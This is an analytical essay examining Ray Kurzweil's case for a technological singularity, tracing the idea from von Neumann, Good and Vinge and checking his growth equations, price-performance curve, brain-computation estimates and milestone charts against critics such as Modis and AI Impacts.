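# Kurzweil's extrapolation to a technological singularity, and the objection that people drive progress

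## What the technological singularity means and where the idea came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological change becomes so fast that it transforms human life in ways no one can predict. Its best-known advocate, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, expects computers to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and the singularity to arrive around 2045. He bases both dates on the claim that technology has sped up throughout history because each generation of tools helps to build the next. Critics have disputed the dates, the data and the definition. A more basic objection is that tools cannot build anything without people, and that the pace of progress has depended on how many able, educated people were working on it.

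Kurzweil did not invent the term, and the people who wrote about the idea before him mostly had something narrower in mind.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops having a finite value, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. Later writers trace the word's use about human history to a sentence in *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. He summarized the conversation without quoting von Neumann, and he did not mention thinking machines.

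Ulam also recorded von Neumann's explanation for why Budapest produced so many brilliant scientists in the decades around the First World War. Von Neumann credited cultural factors that he could not make precise, among them outside pressure on the whole society and a sense that people had to produce the unusual or face extinction. Kurzweil's critics would later prefer this kind of explanation, which attributes discovery to people and their circumstances.

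The British statistician I. J. Good brought thinking machines into the idea of a singularity. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, and expected such machines to design all later machines. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which machines improve the design of machines without waiting for people. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge (1993) quoted this argument at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

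Good's argument does not depend on extrapolating a trend. If it works at all, it would work just as well if technology had advanced slowly for centuries before someone built the machine. The argument has a gap, however, because a machine that can design a better one may not make a large improvement, and the next improvement may not come sooner. Each round might yield less and take longer than the one before, so there would be progress but no explosion. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about that, but the mistake hardly weakens his argument.

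Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, joined Good's machine to von Neumann's word. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge's own list of his work, gives a 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. The 1993 essay, which he wrote for a symposium that NASA sponsored, is the one that people cite. In it Vinge named four ways in which intelligence greater than human might arise:

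- computers that "wake up" and are superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that do the same together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

The first three depend largely on better hardware, which had improved along a steady curve for decades. Mainly because of that curve, Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years away. So he too extrapolated from computing trends, but only to guess when the hardware would be good enough. He thought the cause of the singularity would be superhuman intelligence itself. He read von Neumann as describing ordinary progress, which Vinge thought would bring only more technical riches than anyone could properly absorb.

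Vinge used an analogy from evolution to explain why greater intelligence would speed up progress so much. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, because each variation has to be tried out in the world. People can try out ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such trials at far higher speed would be as big a step beyond people as people were beyond other animals.

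Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity never came. The hardware curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design work that each new generation of hardware required. On his account, the curve depends on human designers, whose abilities are limited, until something more intelligent takes over.

### Kurzweil's sense of the word

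Kurzweil is an inventor whose work includes systems for recognising text and speech and for synthesising music, and he has worked at Google as a principal researcher. In *The Singularity*, a talk that the website Edge published, he explained that most inventors fail because they bring out a product at the wrong time. He began modelling technology trends to time his own products, and then became interested in the trends themselves.

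Kurzweil's first book on the subject, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), ended with the prospect of machines matching human intelligence between 2020 and 2050. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he considered what life would be like after that. His essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) set out the general principle that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up because each stage uses the products of the last. He made the case at book length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and in its sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he maintains that the world has kept to his schedule.

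In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book, Kurzweil (2005) defines the singularity as "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid" that it irreversibly transforms human life. Artificial intelligence is one product of this acceleration, alongside biotechnology and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). In the same chapter, he claims von Neumann as a forerunner and interprets Ulam's recollection of their conversation to mean that progress is exponential, which goes beyond what Ulam wrote.

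The two senses differ in when the feedback starts. For Good and Vinge, it starts when a machine outdoes its designers. Until then people do the designing, and past progress is a poor guide to what comes afterwards. For Kurzweil, the feedback has been running since the first living cells, and a machine smarter than people is a late result of it. Showing that technology has not been accelerating would therefore seriously weaken Kurzweil's case but barely affect Good's.

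The two senses overlap in Kurzweil's account. In 2001 he asked whether progress could keep speeding up once people could no longer think fast enough to keep pace, and granted that unenhanced people could not keep up. His answer was to imagine a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster, for whom one year would be like a millennium. The steepest part of his curve thus requires something much like Good's machine. By 2024 Kurzweil was describing the singularity as the event in which people merge with AI and multiply their brainpower millions of times, which is close to the third of Vinge's routes. He has tended to expect a more gradual arrival than Vinge, who wondered what the world would be like a day or two after the event. The Long Now Foundation's *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), a summary of one of Kurzweil's lectures, reports that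 fellow believers regarded him as somewhat conservative because he expected a "soft takeoff", or gradual transition.

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, departed from Kurzweil's usage by treating "technological singularity" and "intelligence explosion" as two names for the same chain of events. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, on the discussion site LessWrong, criticized his version as the vaguer one, and a commenter there added that it fits the scientific and industrial revolutions about as well as any future event. The complaint seems fair, because Kurzweil sets no threshold for "so rapid" or "so deep", whereas we can say what would count as a machine that outperforms every human designer.

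### The shapes of growth

Much of the argument over Kurzweil is about what kind of curve the data follow, and people use the word "exponential" loosely. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. In double-exponential growth, the growth rate grows exponentially, so the doubling times keep shrinking, but the quantity stays finite at every date. Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a fixed date, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A single technology usually follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, rises fast and then levels off.

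In the table below, each quantity starts at 1 and reaches 2 after ten years. The S-curve has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 20 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 | infinite | 4.0 |
| 30 | 8 | 128 | – | 7.7 |
| 40 | 16 | 32,768 | – | 14 |
| 100 | 1,024 | about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ | – | 92 |

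The exponential column follows the formula 2^(t/10), where t is the year. In the double-exponential column the number of doublings per decade itself doubles, with one in the first decade, two in the second and four in the third, which gives 2^(2^(t/10) − 1). The hyperbolic column is 20/(20 − t), and the division by zero at year 20 is a singularity in the mathematician's sense. (Milder hyperbolic curves shorten each doubling time by some smaller fixed fraction. They take longer to reach infinity, but they get there.)

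Kurzweil's curve is double-exponential. By his figures in the 2001 essay, the computing speed that a fixed sum buys doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. The doubling time shrinks far more slowly than it would on the hyperbola in the table. A quantity on that hyperbola whose first doubling took three years would reach infinity three years later, whereas Kurzweil's first period alone contains about thirteen doublings. Kurzweil himself wrote in 2001 that growth rates "remain finite", and in *The Singularity is Nearer* he calls the word "singularity" a metaphor for people's inability to comprehend so radical a change with their present intelligence.

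Of the curves that keep rising, only a hyperbola has a special date built into its equation. In *The Six Epochs* Kurzweil writes of the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. But an exponential curve grows by the same factor in every decade, so where it appears to bend depends on the scale of the graph. In a parable from the same chapter, lily pads that double every few days cover less than 1 percent of a lake when its owner goes on holiday, and seven doublings later they have covered all of it and killed his fish. The date when this happens depends on the size of the lake. To date human-level AI or the singularity, Kurzweil likewise needs a threshold from outside the curve, which he gets by comparing the output of computers with that of human brains.

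The S-curve raises a different difficulty, which is that an observer cannot distinguish it from an exponential using early figures alone. At year 30 in the table it is only about 4 percent below the exponential, a gap too small to notice in real data, but by year 100 it is lower by a factor of eleven. Kurzweil accepts that every particular technology follows an S-curve and reaches a limit. He replies that a new technology takes over as the old one nears its limit, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, so that a chain of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth. For computing, he counted at least four such transitions by 2001. His argument depends on a successor appearing each time, which the shape of the earlier curves does not guarantee.

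Kurzweil expects the successors because, as he put it in 2024, each advance in information technology makes the next stage easier to design. His critics answer that people do the designing, so progress depends on the supply of able people, or in one version, on a literate "smart fraction" of the population. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil wrote that machines worked out many of the details of computer design under human guidance, and that technology's "full control of its own progression" was still in the future. The dispute is therefore over whether the tools or the people account for the progress made so far.

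## How Kurzweil derives acceleration and arrives at 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil expressed his claim that tools help build better tools as equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book. The equations explain why he expects technology to accelerate, but they contain no dates. To reach 2029 and 2045, he also needed a curve fitted to the price-performance of past computers, an estimate of how much a human brain computes, and several judgements of his own.

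### Computing power and knowledge

The simplest version of the model has three variables. V is the power of computation, in calculations per second per unit of cost. W is "world knowledge", by which Kurzweil means knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t is time. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

V = c₁W

He also assumes that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power:

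dW/dt = c₂V

Here dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge grows, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Replacing V with c₁W gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so the more knowledge there is, the faster it grows. Knowledge therefore grows exponentially, like money at compound interest: W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the knowledge at the start and e is about 2.718. Computing power grows at the same rate because it is proportional to knowledge.

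The equation for dW/dt describes how tools help produce better tools. In his talk for Edge, Kurzweil illustrated this with the history of computer design. Engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and built them with screwdrivers and wire. By the time of the talk, designers chose some high-level parameters and software worked out twelve levels of intermediate design. Kurzweil calls the equation V = c₁W conservative. A better circuit, more efficient wiring and an improved processor design each multiply a computer's speed, so knowledge might raise computing power by more than the equation allows.

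This version of the model yields a constant doubling time, whereas Kurzweil's data show doubling times that shrink. He therefore adds N, the resources that people devote to computation, and assumes that N grows exponentially:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

New knowledge now depends on the total amount of computation, which is N multiplied by V:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The solution is W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)), where exp(x) means e to the power x and W₀ is now just a constant. The growth is double-exponential because the exponent itself grows exponentially. At any moment, knowledge grows at the percentage rate c₁c₂N, so doubling the resources halves the time knowledge takes to double.

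Kurzweil made a slip at this step in his 2001 essay. He called the formula there double-exponential, but it simplifies to a constant raised to the power t². Its growth rate rises by the same amount each year, whereas the growth rate of a double exponential rises by the same percentage. The 2005 version is correct.

### Where people would fit in

None of these equations has a term for people. The closest is N, which Kurzweil describes in two ways. In the 2001 essay, N is expenditure on computation, and multiplying it by V gives the amount of computing that the money buys. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) cites research and development budgets to explain why resources add a second level of exponential growth. He writes that computing grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to an industry with more than a trillion dollars in revenue and correspondingly large budgets by 2005.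 Research budgets pay for researchers as well as machines. If N includes these budgets, the model does represent people, but as spending that is assumed to grow.

If N does not include people, their contribution must be part of the constant c₂, which converts computation into knowledge. Keeping c₂ constant assumes that a given amount of computing yields the same amount of new knowledge however many people use it and however able they are. The model also cannot start without people. If W is zero, then V is zero, no knowledge accumulates, and W stays at zero, so someone had to work out how to build the first calculating machine without the help of one.

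Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, does give human ingenuity a role. He lists two resources that an evolutionary process draws on: the order it has already created, such as software for designing chips, and the "chaos" of its surroundings, which supplies new variations to choose from. Mutations and environmental changes provide the chaos in biology, while human ingenuity and changing markets provide it in technology. He considers both order and chaos relatively unbounded, so he has no reason to ask what would happen if able inventors became scarce.

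We cannot determine from the data whether Kurzweil was right to leave people out, because nobody has measured W. His figures are all for V, and he assumes that W is proportional to V, so a good fit to V is not independent evidence about knowledge or what produces it. Suppose instead that new knowledge depended on the number of engineers, N, and how much they already knew. The equation would be dW/dt = kNW, with k a constant. If N grew exponentially, the solution would be the same double-exponential curve, so Kurzweil's graph is consistent with crediting either tools or people.

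### Why the curve never reaches infinity

Kurzweil also considers equations that do have a singularity in the mathematical sense. In one, dW/dt = C^W with C greater than 1, the rate of discovery rises exponentially with knowledge, so W grows slowly at first and becomes infinite at t = 1/ln C. The equation dW/dt = W² produces hyperbolic growth, as does dW/dt = Wᵃ for any a above 1. W reaches infinity sooner when a is larger.

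He rejects all of these because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite, and because the trends so far match a double exponential. The physical reason is a good one, but it shows only that a hyperbola must break down somewhere before its endpoint, and it could still be accurate for a long time before that. The choice therefore depends mainly on the data. Because he chooses a double exponential, nothing special happens to his curve in 2045.

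Kurzweil's verbal argument probably does not lead to the equation he chose. He says that resources grow because computing becomes more cost-effective, so N ought to depend on V, but in his equations it depends only on the date. If N were proportional to V, then NV would be proportional to W², and the model would reach infinity at a fixed date, an outcome he rejects. The same would happen with a weaker dependence, if N rose as any positive power of V. The model stays finite only because Kurzweil set the growth of resources independently of V.

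A second derivation in the appendix does without N. Kurzweil suggests that pieces of knowledge gain value from one another as the users of a network do. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of the networking system Ethernet, had proposed that a network's value is proportional to n², where n is the number of users. Kurzweil considers this an overstatement. If the internet doubled in size, he says, it would become more valuable to him but not twice as valuable, and he prefers n log n. The equation for knowledge becomes:

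dW/dt = W + W ln W

He gives the solution as W = exp(e^t), which is slightly wrong because that function solves dW/dt = W ln W, without the first W. To solve the full equation, let u = ln W. Then du/dt = 1 + u, so u = Ce^t − 1 and W = exp(Ce^t − 1), where C depends on the starting value. When C is 1, this differs from Kurzweil's answer only by a constant factor of about 2.7, so the curve is still double-exponential. The choice of n log n matters much more than this error, because Metcalfe's n² would have brought back the W² term, and W would again reach infinity in a finite time.

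Kurzweil does not discuss values of a below 1, for which new knowledge becomes harder to produce relative to what people already know. If a is one half, W eventually grows as the square of time, slower than any exponential. Simple exponential growth requires a to be exactly 1. His assumption that V is proportional to W may be conservative compared with the equations that explode, but it still implies faster growth than any value of a below 1.

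### The fitted curve

The appendix turns from theory to data with a formula for S, the number of calculations per second (cps) that $1,000 will buy:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((Year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

In 1900 the inner power equals 1, so S is 10 to the power 6 − 11, or 10⁻⁵ cps, which is about one calculation a day for $1,000. In 2000 the exponent is 20.4 − 11, or 9.4, so S is about 2.5 billion cps. The growth rate rises by a factor of 20.40/6.00, or 3.4, in a century. The table shows values of S for selected years.

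| Year | Cps per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |

Kurzweil takes the capacity of one human brain as 10¹⁶ cps and that of the human race, rounded to ten billion people, as 10²⁶ cps. He correctly calculates that, on this curve, $1,000 buys one brain's worth of computing in about 2023 and the human race's worth in about 2049. One cent buys a brain's worth in about 2037.

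The shrinking doubling time affects the later date much more than the earlier one. If computers had kept improving at the formula's rate for 2000, $1,000 would buy one brain's worth of computing power in 2026, only three years later than on Kurzweil's curve, but would not buy the human race's worth until 2066. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years from the same starting point, the dates would be about 2044 and 2110.

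A more serious problem is that the formula conflicts with the equations. In the model, the growth rate of computing power is proportional to N, the resources devoted to computing. If that growth rate rose by a factor of 3.4 during the twentieth century, N must have risen by the same factor, or about 1.2 percent a year. But Kurzweil describes an industry that grew from a handful of projects to a trillion dollars, which implies a far larger increase. Resources must therefore have become much less effective at raising the growth rate, whereas the model holds their effectiveness constant. His equations do not explain the curve, though it may still describe the data well.

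### How much a brain computes

The 10¹⁶ figure is for what Kurzweil calls functional simulation, which reproduces what each region of the brain does without copying every cell. His 2001 essay had reached a similar number, 2 × 10¹⁶, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The appendix estimates that simulating the important details of every neuron and connection would take 10¹⁹ cps, by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ connections, 10² transactions per second and 10³ calculations per transaction.

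The higher estimate is a thousand times the lower one, but it moves the date only from 2023 to about 2031, because a factor of a thousand is about ten doublings and each doubling takes less than a year by then. Lower estimates also change the date little. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) compared the retina's detection of edges and motion with computer vision programs that do similar work, and rated the retina at 1,000 million instructions per second. The whole brain is 100,000 times larger, so he put it at about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. If we treat an instruction as a calculation, Kurzweil's formula reaches that level in about 2017.

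The Foresight Institute treats Kurzweil's number as a conservative baseline because he expects to simulate neurons and copy the brain's circuit diagram at a fairly low level. That description fits his 10¹⁹ estimate better than the 10¹⁶ on which he bases his dates. The lower figure requires brain regions to be simpler to imitate than their wiring suggests. In 2001 he cited some evidence for this, Lloyd Watts's working model of part of the human auditory system, and reported that such simulations need about a thousand times less computation than the neurons could theoretically perform. But one sensory system is a small sample for judging the rest of the brain.

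Kurzweil was therefore right that even large errors in his estimate of the brain's computing capacity move the date by relatively few years, as long as the doubling continues. The date also depends on how he counted calculations. In the 2001 essay, his figures from 2000 onwards are for the simple operations that neural networks use, which he considered at least a hundred times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. He put the difference at about six years. By his formula, the computing needed to match a brain would cost $1,000 in about 2029 instead of 2023 if the brain performed a hundred times as many calculations.

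### The five computing paradigms

The formula extends a twentieth-century trend well into the twenty-first, although every single technology eventually levels off. Kurzweil's answer is that the trend never belonged to a single technology. In 2001 he plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers by their speed per $1,000, after adjusting for inflation. He divided their history into five paradigms, his word for methods of solving a problem:

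- electromechanical calculators, such as those that processed the 1890 United States census;
- machines built from relays, including one that Allied codebreakers used in the Second World War;
- vacuum-tube computers, such as the one with which the broadcaster CBS predicted Eisenhower's election;
- computers with separate transistors, which served the first space launches;
- integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip.

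Gordon Moore of Intel observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. This pattern, known as Moore's law, covers only integrated circuits, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019. He did not think its end would affect his extrapolation, because he measures calculations per dollar, which can keep rising through better processor designs or a change of technology even when engineers cannot make transistors any smaller. He proposed that the sixth paradigm would replace flat chips with three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes.

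He also explains why a successor should be ready in time. As a technology matures, people see its limit approaching and invest in research on alternatives. By then the next technology usually has a market of its own. In the 1950s, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum. By about 1960, transistors were already established in portable radios, so computer makers could adopt a working product.

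This account gives more reason to expect new technologies to keep replacing old ones than the fact that four such changes had already occurred. But it does not show that each new technology will improve as fast as the one it replaces. Kurzweil's equations do not represent paradigms or the changes between them, so his smooth curve leaves out the stage at which progress would be most likely to stall. His explanation of how the industry gets through that stage depends on people seeing the limit coming and paying for research before they reach it.

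Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, concedes that individual research projects are unpredictable, but compares them to the molecules of a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, yet the laws of thermodynamics reliably predict the properties of the whole gas. The comparison shows that order can emerge from unpredictable parts, but not that technology has this kind of order. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the motion of its molecules, and Kurzweil has no comparable derivation from projects to price-performance.

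### How he reached 2029

In a talk transcribed on the website LifeArchitect under the title *Ray Kurzweil*, he recalls using price-performance data in 1999 to predict human-level AI by 2029. The data can supply only part of that forecast. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil sets out the steps:

1. Supercomputers will have enough power to emulate human intelligence by about 2010.
2. Machines the size of a personal computer will have it by about 2020.
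3. Researchers will have effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s.
4. With both hardware and software in place, computers will pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. In this test, a judge who converses by text tries to tell a machine from a person.

Kurzweil's hardware dates roughly follow the curve. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ cps by 2020, but the formula in his appendix reaches that level in 2023 and gives only about a ninth of it for 2020. The $1,000 price is also a choice, and for a million dollars the formula gives 2013. These differences hardly affect the 2029 date, which depends on the software, because the hardware is ready before then in every case.

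Dettmers (2015), a deep learning researcher, explains that Kurzweil expects the software for human-level AI to arrive later than the hardware because programmers need fast enough computers to develop it. Dettmers's summary puts the hardware in 2020 and human-level AI in 2030. Dettmers adds an example from deep learning, in which sound ideas from the 1990s remained impractical until researchers began running them on graphics processors. The example supports the claim that the software can be developed only after the hardware exists, but it doesn't show how long that development will take.

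Kurzweil expected the software in the 2020s mainly because he thought neuroscientists would work out the brain's methods and engineers would copy them. In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he ties 2029 directly to the completion of this work. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, lists his supporting trends in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. He said that the resolution of brain scanning, the size of brain-scan databases and the building of models were all doubling about once a year.

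These trends do not yield a date in the 2020s. In 2005 Kurzweil counted models of a couple of dozen brain regions out of several hundred. Going from two dozen to several hundred takes about four doublings, so if the number of modelled regions had doubled every year, researchers would have finished by about 2009. He allowed two decades, so he did not calculate the date from the doubling times. The longer estimate was sensible, because researchers can see a brain region more sharply without understanding it. As AI Impacts points out, Kurzweil argues that software will develop quickly but does not measure its progress in years or compare it with that of hardware.

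In 2001 he had also argued that the task was smaller than it looks. The human genome holds about a billion bytes of information, much of it repetitive, so he estimated that about a hundred million bytes, roughly the size of Microsoft Word at the time, specify the brain's initial design. If he is right, the design is simple enough for engineers to copy in principle, but even a short specification can take a very long time to discover. In the same essay he wrote that the most practical way to capture every detail of a brain would be to send billions of tiny robots through its blood vessels, which he expected to be possible by about 2030. His schedule for the software therefore requires researchers to understand the brain well enough to write that software before the tool he considered most practical for studying it exists.

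The curve gives a date for the hardware, provided that 10¹⁶ cps is the right target and the trend holds. Kurzweil then adds the years he judges the software will take. That judgement could be right even if his reasoning is wrong, since programmers might reach human-level AI without relying much on brain scans.

### How he reached 2045

Kurzweil arrives at 2045 by comparing the computing power that people add each year with the capacity of all human brains. AI Impacts has reconstructed the argument from his book. In 2005 the world was spending more than $100 billion a year on computation, and he expected spending to reach $1 trillion by 2030. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second (cps). A trillion dollars would buy a billion times as much, so each year's new machines would add at least 10²⁶ cps, which already equals his estimate for all human brains combined.

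He does not place the singularity there, because he thinks human intelligence will not yet have expanded profoundly enough. By the mid-2040s, he predicts, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ cps and a trillion dollars will buy 10³⁵ cps, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He sets the date of the singularity at that point.

The multiplication is correct, but the figures do not match his formula. For 2045 the formula gives 2.4 × 10²⁴ cps per $1,000, so a trillion dollars would buy only about 24 million times the capacity of the human race. The multiple reaches a billion in 2049. The two stages of his argument are also hard to reconcile. Going from 10¹⁷ cps in about 2032 to 10²⁶ in 2045 requires a doubling roughly every five months, while the formula has doublings of eight to ten months in those years. He gives a range for the early 2030s, and its upper end, 10²⁹ cps of new machines a year, would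 fit the formula well. But his *Singularity q + a* predicts that $1,000 will buy a thousand times the power of a brain in 2030, whereas 10¹⁷ cps soon afterwards would be only ten times the power of a brain.

Errors of this size move the date by a few years at most. The choice of a billion affects the date much more. The table below uses the formula from the appendix and assumes spending of $1 trillion a year throughout.

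| Year's new computing compared with all human brains | Cps that $1,000 must buy | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10¹⁷ | 2026 |
| A thousand times | 10²⁰ | 2034 |
| A million times | 10²³ | 2042 |
| A billion times | 10²⁶ | 2049 |

Kurzweil gives no reason for choosing a billion rather than a million or a thousand. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the developments he expects in the early 2030s would not already transform human life, and suggests that his number makes more sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened. That seems the best reading. If computing power does bring about a transformation, the equivalent of a billion human races is presumably enough, but the calculation cannot show that anything in particular happens at that level.

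AI Impacts also notes that he compares human brains with the computers built in one year, when he should count all the computers in use. The error is small, because with output doubling every eight months, the total would be only about one and a half times the new production. Treating calculations per second as a measure of intelligence is much more questionable. Kurzweil himself wrote in 2001 that sufficient hardware is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human abilities. To reach the figure of a billion, he therefore has to assume that the software of 2029 exists and that its intelligence grows in proportion to the hardware.

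In 2005, Kurzweil tied 2045 to a year's production of computing power, but his later statements tie it to the enhancement of people's own minds. In Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, he describes people multiplying their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The publisher's description of his 2024 book keeps the date but reduces the gain to a millionfold. On an exponential curve, a thousandfold change in the target should move the date by several years. Because the date hasn't moved, it no longer seems to depend on the calculation that first produced it.

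Kurzweil also describes a slower and broader acceleration, in which the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. From this he concludes that progress in the twenty-first century will equal about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. An exact doubling every decade gives about 14,800 years, although he adds that the acceleration is speeding up. Neither 2029 nor 2045 depends on this figure. His evidence for the broader claim is a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, and the price-performance of computers cannot confirm it.

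## Whether the historical record shows the acceleration he describes

Kurzweil's claim covers far more than computers. In a passage that *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes, he says that a serious assessment of the history of technology shows that technological change is exponential. His main evidence is a group of charts in the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the best known of which is "Countdown to Singularity".

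### What the chart plots

Each point on the chart marks a turning point in the history of the universe, life or technology, such as the first mammals or the printing press. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago it happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. One version uses a logarithmic scale only on the vertical axis, while others use it on both, so that each equal step multiplies the number of years by ten. When both axes are logarithmic, the points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

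Many of the dates come from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who published a list of 28 "canonical" milestones in 2002. Modis (2024) writes in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* that Kurzweil presented the data behind them in four figures. But the Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev (2025) explains in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* that he could not trace the data for one of these figures. Kurzweil had already printed a similar chart in 2001, before Modis published his list, so some of the data may have come from elsewhere.

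The table gives eight of the 27 milestones that Kurzweil took from Modis, with ages counted back from the year 2000.

| Milestone | Age in years | Years to the next milestone | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 2 billion | 50% |
| First mammals, birds and dinosaurs | 210 million | 71 million | 34% |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 75% |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 55% |
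| Printing press, scientific method | 539 | 314 | 58% |
| Steam engine, French and American revolutions | 225 | 125 | 56% |
| Electricity, cars, aeroplanes | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Transistor, nuclear energy, structure of DNA | 50 | 45 | 90% |

The line is straight because the gap after a milestone is usually about half the milestone's age, whether that age is billions of years or a century, as the last column shows. On average, each milestone is 44 percent as old as the one before it.

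### Whether memory alone could draw the line

People know the recent past in much finer detail than the distant past, and this could produce the same pattern without any acceleration. Suppose someone lists about as many important events from 10 to 100 years ago as from 100 to 1,000 years ago, and as many again from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago. The gaps between events will then be roughly proportional to their age, and the points will follow a straight line on Kurzweil's axes whatever happened.

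The list seems to group ancient events more broadly than recent ones. One milestone, dated to 430 million years ago, combines the Cambrian explosion (the rapid appearance of most major groups of animals) with the first trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, events that took place over some 200 million years. The aeroplane and the transistor, by contrast, are separate milestones 50 years apart. Grouping recent events as broadly as ancient ones would make the whole of human history a single milestone.

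Kurzweil replies that fifteen independent lists, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, show the same trend. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the trend reflects one person's taste, but all the compilers could still share a bias, and they were all looking back from about the same date.

Lists compiled in other periods would be a better test. Korotayev mentions an early attempt by the American historian Henry Adams, who tried in 1909 to calculate when the acceleration of human history would reach its limit and got 1921 by one method and 2025 by another. If fading memory creates the pattern, the endpoint should fall soon after the date of writing. Adams's first result fits that prediction and his second does not, but two results from one author are too few to settle the question.

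Modis himself came to take the objection seriously. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) recalls a woman telling him he should have included Facebook among his milestones because it was as important as the internet, and he wonders whether people a thousand years from now will have heard of either. He concedes that fading memory alone would be enough to explain the pattern in the milestones.

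### Modis against Kurzweil's use of his data

In *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's book, Modis (2006) had already attacked the claim of fifteen independent sources. He explains that he had collected fourteen lists, of which only twelve were independent. Modis had added the dates to one of the other two, which a Nobel laureate had supplied without any, and had filled the second with his own guesses. The twelve independent lists had heavily influenced both. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class. Only the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" gave dates for the whole period from the Big Bang to the twentieth century. Kurzweil then added the average that Modis had calculated from thirteen of the lists and counted it as a fifteenth source.

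The way Modis combined the lists is also a problem, because it tends to space old milestones further apart. He sorted 302 entries into time bins that grow wider the further back they go, and treated each cluster of entries as one milestone. Wide bins cannot separate ancient events that happened close together. The method also blurs dates, placing the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs at about 55 million years ago instead of 66 million because Modis averaged it with later events.

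Modis did not reject his data, and he accepted that change had accelerated, but he objected to extrapolating it. He thought all natural growth follows S-curves, because its rate depends both on how much growth has already happened and on how much remains. He therefore tried to estimate how far the ceiling is from Kurzweil's "knee of the curve". In 2006 he looked at world population, American oil production and the number of transistors on a chip, and placed the knee at between 3 and 28 percent of the ceiling. On that basis, he expected any trend to grow by a factor of less than 100 after its knee. He read from Kurzweil's graph that computers would reach 6 × 10²³ operations per second in 2045, so by his estimate they should never exceed 10²⁵. Kurzweil's forecasts go to 10⁵⁰ and beyond.

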